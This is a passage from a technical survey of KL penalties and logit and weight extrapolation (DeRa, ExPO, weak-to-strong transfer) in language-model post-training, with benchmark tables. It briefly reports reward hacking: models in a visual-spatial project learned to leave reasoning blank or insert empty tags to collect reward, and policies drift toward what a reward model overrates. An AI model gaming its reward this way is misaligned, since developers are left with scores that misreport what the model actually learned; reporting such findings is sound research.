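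*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes such stalls to growing divergence from a fixed reference, which eventually dominates the objective. This explanation is puzzling when β is so small. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with unreliable checkers, the penalty pulls the log-odds of a wrong answer back toward their value under the reference, at a rate of β times the distance between the two. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimum at β = 0.0001 shifts the log-odds by 10,000, so the penalty is no constraint in practice.

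The stalls may instead come from how the NVIDIA team estimated the divergence. Their estimate grows with the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's. If the policy generates text that is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the penalty is about 1, as large as the reward for a correct answer. A reset returns all these ratios to 1.

### Relaxing the penalty on decisive tokens

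Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, kept the reference fixed but weakened the KL penalty where the reference's predictions were uncertain. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 49% of sums of two eight-digit numbers right. Failures usually came from a few "critical tokens". For example, the model sometimes closed the list when it should have copied the eighth digit. Its predictions were also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

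The prioritised KL penalty multiplies the log-ratio at each token by Jᵇ. J is the reference's certainty, equal to 1 when it puts all its probability on one next token and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly. With b = 150, 86% of the penalty remains if J is 0.999, 22% if J is 0.99, and almost none if J is 0.9. Average certainty was 0.13 lower at the critical tokens than at the others, so almost none of the penalty remained there.

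The model learned eight-digit addition faster with this change. Under the ordinary penalty, its probability of choosing the right critical token often fell back to its starting value. The size of the benefit is unclear. In a test with nine random seeds, Vassoyan and colleagues found only a slight advantage for values of b from 10 to 500, with wide error margins. Performance dropped drastically at b = 10,000, which removes the penalty from all but the most certain tokens, so the penalty apparently helps on tokens other than the critical ones.

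The main comparison used a KL coefficient of 5, far above the usual range, and a weaker uniform penalty might have produced some of the same gain. The method also doesn't help where the reference is confidently wrong, because the penalty stays at full strength there.

### Recipes without a penalty

Liu, Diao and colleagues cite four projects from 2025 (DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork) that argued the penalty should be removed because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, according to Lambert.

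Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, also set β to zero when training agents to work in a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The team kept training stable in other ways, including larger groups of samples and higher numerical precision in the last layer. They also ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the policy generated them. This last rule limits how far the policy moves from its recent version but lets it drift from the original model over a long run.

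Others found they needed a penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without one and that β = 0.0001 prevented this, though the collapse may have been due to the task. Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive β to avoid collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that removing the penalty suits models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas their model could already reason coherently. Without a penalty, its output quickly became much less varied early in training. A small penalty slowed this decline, but so did two methods that don't use a reference.

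*A Comedy of Estimators* gives the most direct evidence that a penalty can hold back a model with a reliable reward. It reports training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. Larger values gave lower accuracy, both on the training task and on science questions outside it. The formula for π* predicts a shortfall at β = 1, where the optimum in the earlier example rose only from 20% to 40%. At β = 0.1, the predicted shortfall in that example is negligible, so any loss from a penalty that small probably comes from slower or less stable training.

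These runs were on-policy, meaning they trained on responses that the current policy had just produced. When the responses came from versions of the policy up to ten updates old, training without a penalty became unstable, and a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised it. The paper also found that one common way of coding the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise, so a recipe with a positive β may have no working penalty.

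### Staying close without a penalty

On-policy training can keep a policy near the reference even when β is zero. One example is training with natural gradient steps, which measure distance by the change in output probabilities. A small step of size ε multiplies each response's probability by about exp(εr), as would a penalised round with β = 1/ε. By the result for repeated rounds, t such steps lead to the optimum for a penalty of 1/(εt). Taking fewer steps therefore acts like a larger penalty, much as stopping at time t matched a ridge penalty of 1/t in regression.

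With a right-or-wrong reward, this path leads toward Dymetman's limit, which is the reference model conditioned on its answer being right. The limit's divergence from the reference is −ln p, where p is how often the reference is right. The divergence is 0.7 if p is 50%, 1.6 if p is 20% and 4.6 if p is 1%, so a model can go from mostly wrong to always right without diverging very far from the reference.

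Ordinary gradient steps follow this path only roughly. If every response has its own adjustable score, they raise the scores of likelier correct answers faster than those of rarer ones. The policy then drifts toward the correct answer that was most likely under the reference, which would help explain the loss of variety in the NVIDIA experiments.

Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that on-policy training ends closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does, for the same performance on the new task. Training on the model's own responses accounted for the whole difference. Over about a million episodes of training OLMo 2 7B at β = 0, the divergence rose and then fluctuated, while the reward kept climbing.

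Because of this closeness, the reference keeps some influence even without the penalty. On-policy training can reinforce only what the policy produces, which creates a problem that Cha and Cho (2025) call a sampling trap in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 samples has a 3% chance of including it. In the terminal-agent project, every attempt failed in roughly 40% of groups, although some of those tasks may have been impossible. Cha and Cho recommend aligning a large model before distilling it into a smaller one, because distillation tends to discard rare behaviour that alignment might need.

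### Learned and checked rewards

Training without a penalty is riskier with a learned reward than with a program that marks answers right or wrong. With the program, GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt once every sampled answer is right. A learned reward model gives slightly different scores to almost any two responses, so training keeps changing the model, shifting it towards whatever the reward model overrates. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues' model trained without the penalty produced gibberish.

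Checked rewards can also be wrong. In the visual-spatial project, models learned to leave their reasoning blank, and when the researchers rewarded length, some added empty tags instead. Ivison and colleagues had a language model inspect the programs that checked their terminal tasks, and it judged 76.4% of the programs too weak to enforce a correct solution. They repaired most of the faulty tasks, dropped the rest and trained again, still without a KL penalty. The score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose from 59.8% to 65.6%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 it rose from 27.3% to 29.6%, a gain within the margin of error.

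## Extrapolating in the output probabilities

A developer who suspects that β was too high can check without retraining the model at a lower value. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeRa, a method that combines a trained model with its reference during text generation to approximate the policy for any other β.

### From one penalty to another

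Because the optimal policy at strength β is the reference times exp(r/β), rescaled, dividing it by the reference recovers exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. With a penalty of β/λ, the multiplier would be exp(λr/β), which is the same quantity to the power λ. So

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

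The formula no longer contains the reward, so we can use it without knowing the reward. Setting λ = 2 corresponds to halving the penalty, and λ = 0.5 to doubling it. In the earlier example, training at β = 1 raised the probability from 1% under the reference model to 2.7%. Setting λ = 2 raises it to 6.9%, exactly what training at β = 0.5 would give.

Scaling every coefficient by the same factor worked badly for ridge regression because ridge shrinks some coefficients more than others. The KL penalty divides every reward by the same β, so if a policy has reached the optimum of the penalized objective, multiplying all its log-ratios by the same factor is the right correction.

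In a policy that stopped early, by contrast, some log-ratios may be close to their targets while others have barely moved. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the reference margin is −3 and DPO's fading signal has left the policy's margin at −1. Extrapolation gives a margin of −3 + 2λ, so any λ above 1.5 puts the pair in the right order. The same λ also widens the margins of pairs that DPO had already ranked correctly.

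### One token at a time

Rescaling whole responses would require a sum over all of them, so DeRa applies the formula to each token instead. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If h_trained and h_ref are the two models' logits, DeRa samples the next token from

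$$\text{softmax}\big(\lambda\, h_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

It then adds the token to the text and runs both models again to choose the next one. Running two models takes roughly twice the time and memory, which is one reason to extrapolate the weights instead, as the next section describes.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens:

| Token | Reference (λ = 0) | Trained (λ = 1) | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
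|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 35% | 0.7% |
| B | 39% | 45% | 44% | 2.5% |
| C | 1% | 5% | 21% | 97% |

The log probabilities can serve as logits. For token C they are −4.61 in the reference model and −3.00 in the trained model, so the combined logit at λ = 2 is 2 × (−3.00) + 4.61, or −1.39. The combined logits for A and B are −0.88 and −0.66. Exponentiating gives 0.42 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.25 for C, and dividing each by their sum gives the λ = 2 column.

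Training made both B and C more likely, but C gains most from extrapolation because its probability rose fivefold, from 1% to 5%. By λ = 5, C has almost all of the probability. This is an improvement if C is the start of a much better answer, but if its rise during training was partly accidental, extrapolation has greatly enlarged a small error.

The token-by-token rule only approximates the whole-response formula, because it doesn't account for what follows each token. Suppose the reference and the trained model both begin a response with X or Y, with equal probability. X has one continuation, while Y has a bad one and a good one, and training has raised the probability of the good one from 10% to 50%. At λ = 2, DeRa still picks Y half the time, because both models give it the same probability, and then picks the good continuation 90% of the time, so it produces the good response 45% of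 the time. The whole-response formula produces it 66% of the time, because it also raises the probability of Y to account for the good continuation. The two rules always give the same probabilities at λ = 0 and λ = 1, but generally differ at other values.

### How closely it matches retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues first tested DeRa with a hand-written reward. A small model summarised news articles and lost a point if the summary was not between 40 and 50 tokens long. Over a range of λ, DeRa earned about as much reward as models retrained at the corresponding β, and its summaries had similar lengths. Weakening the penalty, by raising λ in DeRa or lowering β in retraining, increased the reward but made the summaries worse, as judged by Google's PaLM 2.

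Liu, Guo and colleagues ran a more realistic test on summaries of Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and a policy trained by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. They tried λ from 0.5 to 10, retrained a model at each matching β, and had PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. Some values of λ above 1 raised the win rate, and so did retraining with a weaker penalty. Judged by PaLM 2, the original policy had stopped short, at least partly because of the penalty.

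For a model trained with DPO on the same task, also at β = 0.1, the λ selected with DeRa was below 1. The same β was therefore too weak a penalty for DPO but too strong for the other algorithm, so β alone is a poor guide to whether a model stopped short.

As λ grew, DeRa also matched the retrained models less closely on one measure, how often a model gives the human-preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. Win rates stayed close even for λ above 1.

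Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, already scored about as high on MT-Bench at λ = 1 as at any λ between 0 and 2, though MT-Bench is too coarse to rule out a modest undershoot. The score at λ = 0.5 was also close to the peak, so the team retrained Zephyr with twice the penalty. Its MT-Bench score barely changed, from 7.37 to 7.23, while its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 12.7% to 30.0%.

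Large values of λ damage the text. Asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr's reference model gave instructions and the trained model refused. At λ = 10 the model still refused, but it ran words together and misspelled them. In another test, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding any. At λ = 2 the text had fewer invented arguments than at very low λ, but at λ = 5 the model copied the list word for word and inserted stray characters. The three-token example suggests that this damage occurs because extrapolation favours tokens with large log-ratios, and a token to which both models give very low probability can have a large log-ratio by chance.

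### Gains at λ = 2

The largest reported gains from DeRa on chat benchmarks come from Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. They fine-tuned four base models on example conversations, ran DPO for one pass over UltraFeedback, and then applied DeRa at λ = 2. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, the MT-Bench figures are for the first turn, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B:

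| Model | AlpacaEval: λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Arena-Hard: λ = 1 | λ = 2 | MT-Bench: λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 | 7.66 | 7.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 8.21 | 8.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 | 6.98 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 7.49 | 7.09 |

Both larger models improved on every benchmark. Raw win rates rose by 10.7 points for Llama and 13.8 for Qwen, slightly more than length-controlled win rates did, so longer answers explain only a small part of the gain.

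The results for the two smaller models are less reliable. At λ = 2, both have a length-controlled win rate of 4.50% and a raw win rate of 4.97%. Two different models are very unlikely to match on both figures, so one row is probably a copying error. The low figures are plausible for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which also got worse on the other benchmarks. They are harder to believe for Llama-3.2-3B, whose Arena-Hard score rose by 8.2 points, although its MT-Bench score fell. Extrapolation therefore seems to have hurt the 1.5B model, but its effect on the 3B model is unclear.

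Retraining Qwen2.5-7B with half the penalty worked less well than extrapolating with λ = 2, which suggests that extrapolation does more than imitate a smaller penalty. The DPO model in the table used β = 0.01. While tuning their settings, Zhu, Xie and colleagues also ran the same training at β = 0.005, and the resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.9%, far below the 36.5% from extrapolation.

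The most likely explanation is that neither run came near its optimum. In one pass at a low learning rate, how far a policy moves depends mainly on the number and size of its steps, so halving β makes little difference. If so, extrapolation compensates more for early stopping than for the penalty. But raising the learning rate tenfold reduced the win rate to 12.1% at β = 0.01 and 6.1% at β = 0.005. The slow run seems to have found a better direction, and extrapolation then went further along it. These tests always took the most likely token, so the gain cannot have come simply from less random sampling, which is one form of the sharpening discussed in a later section.

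### What improves and what gets worse

Zhu, Xie and colleagues also built a version that needs only one model. They copied the network's bottom layer, set the copy to pass its input through unchanged, and trained only that copy. The input goes through the network twice, once with the new layer and once without, and the two sets of logits play the parts of the trained and reference models. At λ = 1, this adapter did about as well as full DPO training. The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B as λ changed:

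| λ | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench, second turn | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 7.01 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 14.2 | 7.53 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 25.7 | 6.70 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 30.7 | 5.94 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 31.0 | 5.58 | 65.5 |

The adapter model undershot at λ = 1 by the first measure but had already overshot by the other two. Zhu, Xie and colleagues attribute the second-turn decline to UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations. A second pass of supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations removed most of that decline. The fully trained model's second-turn score instead rose from 7.80 to 8.28 at λ = 2. The adapter also gained less from extrapolation on Llama-3.1-8B, where the win rate peaked at 22.0% at λ = 1.5, up from 20.5%.

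Another of their experiments extrapolated in the opposite direction. They trained an adapter to make a 7B reasoning model answer quickly, which cut its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, from 51.7% to 11.3%. At λ = −0.25, which moves the original model away from the quick one, the score was 55.0%, and scores on two other mathematics tests also improved. Nothing had pulled the original model toward the quick one, so this gain cannot have come from undoing shrinkage, which shows that moving away from a worse model can help for other reasons.

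### Training toward the extrapolated policy

To avoid running two models, a developer can train one to reproduce the combined probabilities, a form of distillation. Zhu, Xie and colleagues did this with a 1.5B reasoning model as the reference and DeepScaleR, a version of it with further reinforcement learning on mathematics, as the trained model. DeepScaleR took 3,800 GPU-hours to train, whereas each distilled model took only 200 steps. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts per problem:

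| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | Tokens per AIME24 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | 12,602 |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 10,678 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 8,520 |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 8,091 |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 7,441 |
| Distilled, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 6,297 |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 6,004 |

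The gain at λ = 1.5 is weak evidence of undershoot. It amounts to nine more correct answers out of 240 on AIME24 and one more on AIME25, with no gain on MATH-500. The decline at higher λ is much clearer. By λ = 10, the AIME24 score had fallen back to the reference model's level, although the answers were half as long.

Extrapolating in stages worked worse than taking a single large step. Repeating the λ = 2 procedure with the distilled model in place of DeepScaleR should give λ = 4, and repeating it again should give λ = 8. The resulting models scored 29.2% and 14.6% on AIME24, respectively, probably because errors from one round of distillation carried over into the next.

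There was no distilled model at λ = 1, so distillation itself may have produced some of the gain. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, included that comparison. They used reinforcement learning to turn a 4B model into a mathematics specialist, then trained the original model to match the specialist's probabilities, extrapolated by λ, on responses it generated itself. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was as follows:

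| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 |
| Specialist | 46.0 |
| Specialist with 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 |
| Distilled, λ = 1 | 46.5 |
| Distilled, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 |

Distillation alone accounts for 0.5 points of the two-point gain and extrapolation for the other 1.5. Fifty steps of extrapolated distillation also beat 100 more steps of ordinary training. On programming problems, λ = 1.25 scored 62.1%, compared with 60.8% at λ = 1 and 61.2% for the specialist. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model then exploits the log-ratio as it would a flawed reward, by favoring tokens whose log-ratios are too large.

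### Extrapolation without a KL penalty

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) reports that extrapolation improved reasoning accuracy, mainly in models trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. This suggests that extrapolation doesn't work only by weakening the penalty.

The team extrapolated only at selected tokens. In a separate experiment, they let a base model write each answer, but when it chose a token that reinforcement learning had made much less likely, they substituted the trained model's choice. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. A larger λ would therefore help little on most tokens, and leaving them alone avoids amplifying chance differences between the two models.

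Early stopping could explain gains of this kind. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They tracked the log-probabilities of fixed pieces of text during reinforcement learning with checked answers. For most tokens, a straight line over training steps fitted the changes well (R² above 0.7), so continuing the line between two checkpoints should approximate a later one. When they extrapolated the logits of DeepScaleR checkpoints this way, the average score on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark was 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

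Extrapolation here did better than the training it was meant to predict. Wang and colleagues explain that it avoids the instability that sets in late in a run. In that case the trained model had not simply stopped too soon, since more training would not have reached the same place. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same rule within training, as an estimate of where the policy is heading. (Its λ is the extra step, so its 0 is 1 here.)

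### Borrowing the log-ratio from a smaller model

The log-ratio acts as a reward, so it need not come from the model that developers want to improve. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on a small model and transferred the change to a larger one. The target for the large model is

$$\pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref, large}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref, small}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

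Training minimises the squared gap between the large model's log-ratio, divided by λ, and the small model's log-ratio, averaged over tokens. It uses only the preferred responses in the dataset. The main runs used λ = 10 (the paper's γ = 0.1), with a 1.5B model as the small one and a 7B model as the large one. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates for the 7B model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

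| Starting model | AlpacaEval: start | DPO | Transfer | Arena-Hard: start | DPO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, base | 11.5 | 14.1 | 26.8 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 30.7 | 32.1 | 47.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |

The small model's log-ratio could help a larger model even when the small model did not improve. DPO lowered the Arena-Hard score of Llama-3.2-1B from 12.6% to 11.2%, yet transferring its log-ratio raised Llama-3.1-8B from 48.3% to 57.2%. The signal also did not depend on good training text, since the Qwen instruct model's score still rose, from 34.4% to 40.3% with a different judge, when Zhu, He and colleagues trained it on the rejected responses instead.

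A further experiment separates extrapolation from transfer. Zhu, He and colleagues gave the base 7B model its own DPO log-ratio to match, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Its Arena-Hard score was 10.9% at λ = 1, close to the DPO model's 11.2%, and rose to 14.9% at λ = 2 and 15.3% at λ = 10. With the same judge, it scored 27.7% when it matched the 1.5B model's log-ratio instead. Raising λ with the 7B model's own log-ratio therefore added about 4 points, and switching to the small model's log-ratio added about 12 more. The authors don't explain why the small model's log-ratio worked better.

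A weaker penalty would not have produced the gain on the instruct model. Every DPO run with β between 0.05 and 3 finished below the starting Arena-Hard score of 39.7%, and the weakest penalty (β = 0.05) scored lowest, at 35.7%. Here DPO was moving the model in an unhelpful direction, and changing β did not correct that.

Yang and colleagues transferred a log-ratio from a large model to a smaller one. With a 30B teacher and a 4B student, λ = 1.25 raised average accuracy in mathematics from 42.6% to 45.3%. They measured the teacher's log-ratio against the student's original model, so the log-ratio reflected both what the teacher had learned in training and differences due to its size. In a second experiment, with a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student, they measured it against the teacher's earlier checkpoint. This improved the results further in both mathematics and programming, but it requires a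 checkpoint that developers often do not release.

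## Extrapolating in the weights

DeRa has to run two models for every token it generates. ExPO, the method introduced in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extrapolates the weights instead and leaves a single model that costs no more to run than before. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the supervised checkpoint and θ₁ for those of the aligned model, the new weights are

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

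At λ = 1.3, every weight has moved 30% further than training moved it. (The paper adds α times the change to the aligned model, so α = 0.3 there.)

When the change in the weights is very small, the logits change in proportion to it, and ExPO gives nearly the same model as DeRa at the same λ. The two differ for larger changes, because each layer multiplies changed weights by inputs that earlier layers have also changed. Suppose a weight and its input are both 1, and training raises each by 0.01. The output rises by 0.0201, of which 0.0001 is the product of the two changes. At λ = 9, this product grows 81-fold to 0.0081, while the rest of the rise grows ninefold to 0.18. The product is still a small share of the rise in one layer, but its effects can add up over the dozens of layers in a large model.

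### The first-order argument

The case for ExPO starts from a Taylor expansion. Let ω(θ) be some measure of how good a model with weights θ is. If the change in the weights is small, quality along the line is approximately

$$\omega(\theta_\lambda) \approx \omega(\theta_0) + \lambda\,\nabla\omega(\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

Setting λ = 1 shows that the product on the right is about ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀), which is positive if training improved the model. A larger λ should then improve the model further.

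The argument assumes that the whole move, λ times the original change, is small enough for quality to change roughly linearly along it. The ExPO team supports this with measurements of zephyr-7b-dpo, a chat model that Hugging Face trained with DPO. DPO changed its weights about 1/28 as much as supervised fine-tuning had. The team also scored several open models with two reward models, and the scores generally rose as λ increased from 0 to 1.

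A linear approximation has no maximum, so it can't be used to find where to stop. Suppose instead that the gain in quality is gλ − ½hλ², where g is the initial rate of improvement and h measures how quickly it tails off. Quality then peaks at λ = g/h. The aligned model (λ = 1) beats the supervised checkpoint (λ = 0) whenever the peak is beyond 0.5, but extrapolation helps only if the peak is beyond 1. An improvement from training therefore doesn't establish that extrapolation will help. Scores at values of λ between 0 and 1 are better evidence, because a curve that is still climbing at λ = 1 probably peaks later.

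The KL penalty would make the proxy reward climb in this way even in a fully trained model, because it keeps the policy from reaching that reward's peak. Early stopping would have the same effect.

### Stopping DPO early

To see how the gain depends on the amount of training, the ExPO team took zephyr-7b-dpo's supervised checkpoint and trained it on UltraFeedback for 10%, 20% and 40% of the usual 478 steps. The released model served as the fully trained one. For each model, they chose the λ with the highest average score from an open reward model on 1,000 held-out prompts. They then ran AlpacaEval, which has different prompts and a different judge:

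| Share of DPO training | Best λ | Length-controlled: before | After | Raw: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 10.4 | 16.3 | 5.9 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 21.3 | 8.6 | 22.7 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 12.1 | 17.7 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 18.0 |

In the first three rows, extrapolation mostly substitutes for training that had not happened yet. If the weights moved in a straight line at a constant speed, 9 times the first 10% would reach 90% of the way to the end of the full run, and the 20% and 40% models would reach 70% and 60%. Weights do not move that evenly in real training, but by this rough measure all three extrapolations stop short of where the full run ended. Only extrapolating from the fully trained model clearly goes past the end of the run, and it gains almost 3 points.

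The 20% model beats the full run by 4 points after extrapolation, although it seems to have moved less far, so it probably moved in a better direction. The ExPO team suspects that longer training teaches the model to favour longer responses, since preferred responses in UltraFeedback average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. This does not explain why the 40% model did worse than the full run after extrapolation. The team trained only one model for each duration, so chance may explain some of these differences.

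Extrapolation also made the answers longer. On the held-out prompts, their average length rose from 262 to 541 tokens for the 10% model and from 294 to 567 for the 20% model. This helps explain why the 10% model gained 12 points in raw win rate but only about 6 after the correction for length.

Reward scores fell sharply when λ was too large. The 40% model's score peaked at a λ of about 1.5, but by 1.6 it was already below that of the original model (λ = 1). If the score had followed a parabola with the same peak, it would have stayed above the original's until λ = 2. The 20% model peaked at 3.5 and was worse than the original at 5. When λ was far too large, models produced gibberish or failed to end their responses. The best λ may therefore depend more on the point at which the text breaks down than on how far the original model had undershot.

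Extrapolation did save computing time. Full training took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 3 for the 20% run and the search for λ together.

### More training or a better direction

If extrapolation only replaced missing training, other ways of training harder should achieve the same result. The ExPO team varied the 20% run to test this. These are reward-model scores on the same 1,000 prompts that they used to choose λ, so small gains deserve little weight:

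| Change to the 20% run | Before | Best λ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 3.5 | 6.08 |
| Two passes over the data | 4.93 | 1.3 | 5.06 |
| Three passes | 4.47 | none | no gain |
| Double the learning rate | 5.20 | 1.5 | 5.54 |
| RMSprop optimiser | 4.88 | 1.4 | 5.08 |
| AdaGrad optimiser | 3.42 | 16.0 | 6.25 |
| Most length-biased pairs first | 5.05 | 1.4 | 5.11 |

Training harder improved the model before extrapolation but left much less for extrapolation to add. None of the extra training in the table improved the model as much as extrapolating from the original run did. The best final score came from AdaGrad, which had improved the model least before extrapolation. Zhu, Xie and colleagues saw something similar with DeRa, where a slow run followed by extrapolation beat a run with a higher learning rate.

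After three training passes, extrapolation did not help at all. The ExPO paper attributes this to the weights having moved too far for the first-order approximation to hold. But the score before extrapolation had fallen from 4.93 after the second pass to 4.47 after the third, so training itself may have gone past the best point.

The last row shows what happens when the training data push the model in a bad direction. The team sorted the pairs so that the model trained first on those where the preferred response was longer by the widest margin. Its answers grew to 748 tokens on average, and before extrapolation it scored higher than the ordinary 20% model, which suggests that the reward model also favours length. Yet it gained only 0.06 from extrapolation, and a model trained on 40% of the data in this order gained nothing. A high score at λ = 1 is therefore weak evidence that going further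 in the same direction will help.

### Twelve released models

The ExPO team then applied the method to twelve models that other developers had released, trying λ from 1.1 to 1.5. These are AlpacaEval win rates:

| Model | Training | Best λ | Raw: before | After | Length-controlled: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B alpha | DPO | 1.3 | 6.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| Zephyr-7B beta | DPO | 1.1 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
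| Tulu-2-7B | DPO | 1.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Tulu-2-13B | DPO | 1.5 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Tulu-2-70B | DPO | 1.5 | 15.4 | 23.0 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| Snorkel-7B | Iterative DPO | 1.3 | 24.7 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Iterative DPO | 1.3 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| Starling-7B alpha | RLHF | 1.2 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 19.5 |
| Starling-7B beta | RLHF | 1.5 | 26.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.4 |
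| InternLM2-1.8B | RLHF | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | RLHF | 1.5 | 20.5 | 28.1 | 18.3 | 22.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | RLHF | 1.5 | 36.1 | 46.2 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

Every model improved on both measures. The average gain was 4.4 points in raw win rate but only 2.1 with the length correction, so about half of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. The gap was widest for InternLM2-20B, which gained 10.1 points before the correction and 2.4 after it. Several of the smaller gains are within sampling error, but it is unlikely that all twelve models improved by chance. MT-Bench scores also rose for all twelve, by 0.02 to 0.37 points.

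By the length-controlled measure, then, these models stopped short. For seven of them, the best λ was 1.5, the largest value the team tried, so their scores may still have been rising. But in the 40% run, the score dropped steeply just past the best λ, so a larger value might not have helped these models either.

The KL penalty can't be the cause in every case. The team also extrapolated models that Meng and colleagues had trained with seven methods, starting from Mistral and from Llama-3. Reward scores improved for 13 of the 14 models, including the two SimPO models, whose training loss contains no reference model. The Llama-3 SimPO model rose from 4.89 to 5.21 at λ = 1.4. The Mistral one rose only from 5.88 to 5.95 at λ = 1.1, which could be due to choosing λ on the same prompts. If the SimPO models had stopped short, something else was the cause, such as a low learning rate or a short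 run.

### Where ExPO fails

Storm-7B, which had been through three rounds of iterative DPO, collapsed at λ = 1.1. The ExPO paper suggests that it had overfitted to the reward model used in those rounds. If so, the original model was probably already close to the point where its text breaks down, though its benchmark scores did not show this.

Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its supervised checkpoint usually failed too. Some of the resulting models had trouble ending a response or produced formatting tokens in the wrong places. Supervised fine-tuning uses higher learning rates and more steps than preference training, so it changes the weights much more. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025), however, reports improvements from extrapolating at this stage.

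Even successful extrapolation can damage other abilities. In the Zephyr experiments, DPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but lowered them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. ExPO pushed both changes further. The twelve released models mostly showed the same pattern, but the additional losses were usually smaller. Increasing λ can correct an undershoot on one measure while worsening an overshoot on another, as it did for Zhu, Xie and colleagues' adapter.

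*LoX* (2025) tested ExPO on Llama models at λ = 2.25, well beyond the range that worked for the released models. Ratings fell for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The paper's own method extrapolates only the strongest directions in the weight change, and its ratings fell less at the same λ. Stretching every direction equally was also a poor correction for ridge regression. In a neural network, the weaker directions may contain more training noise, which extrapolation amplifies.

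### Straight lines in reinforcement learning

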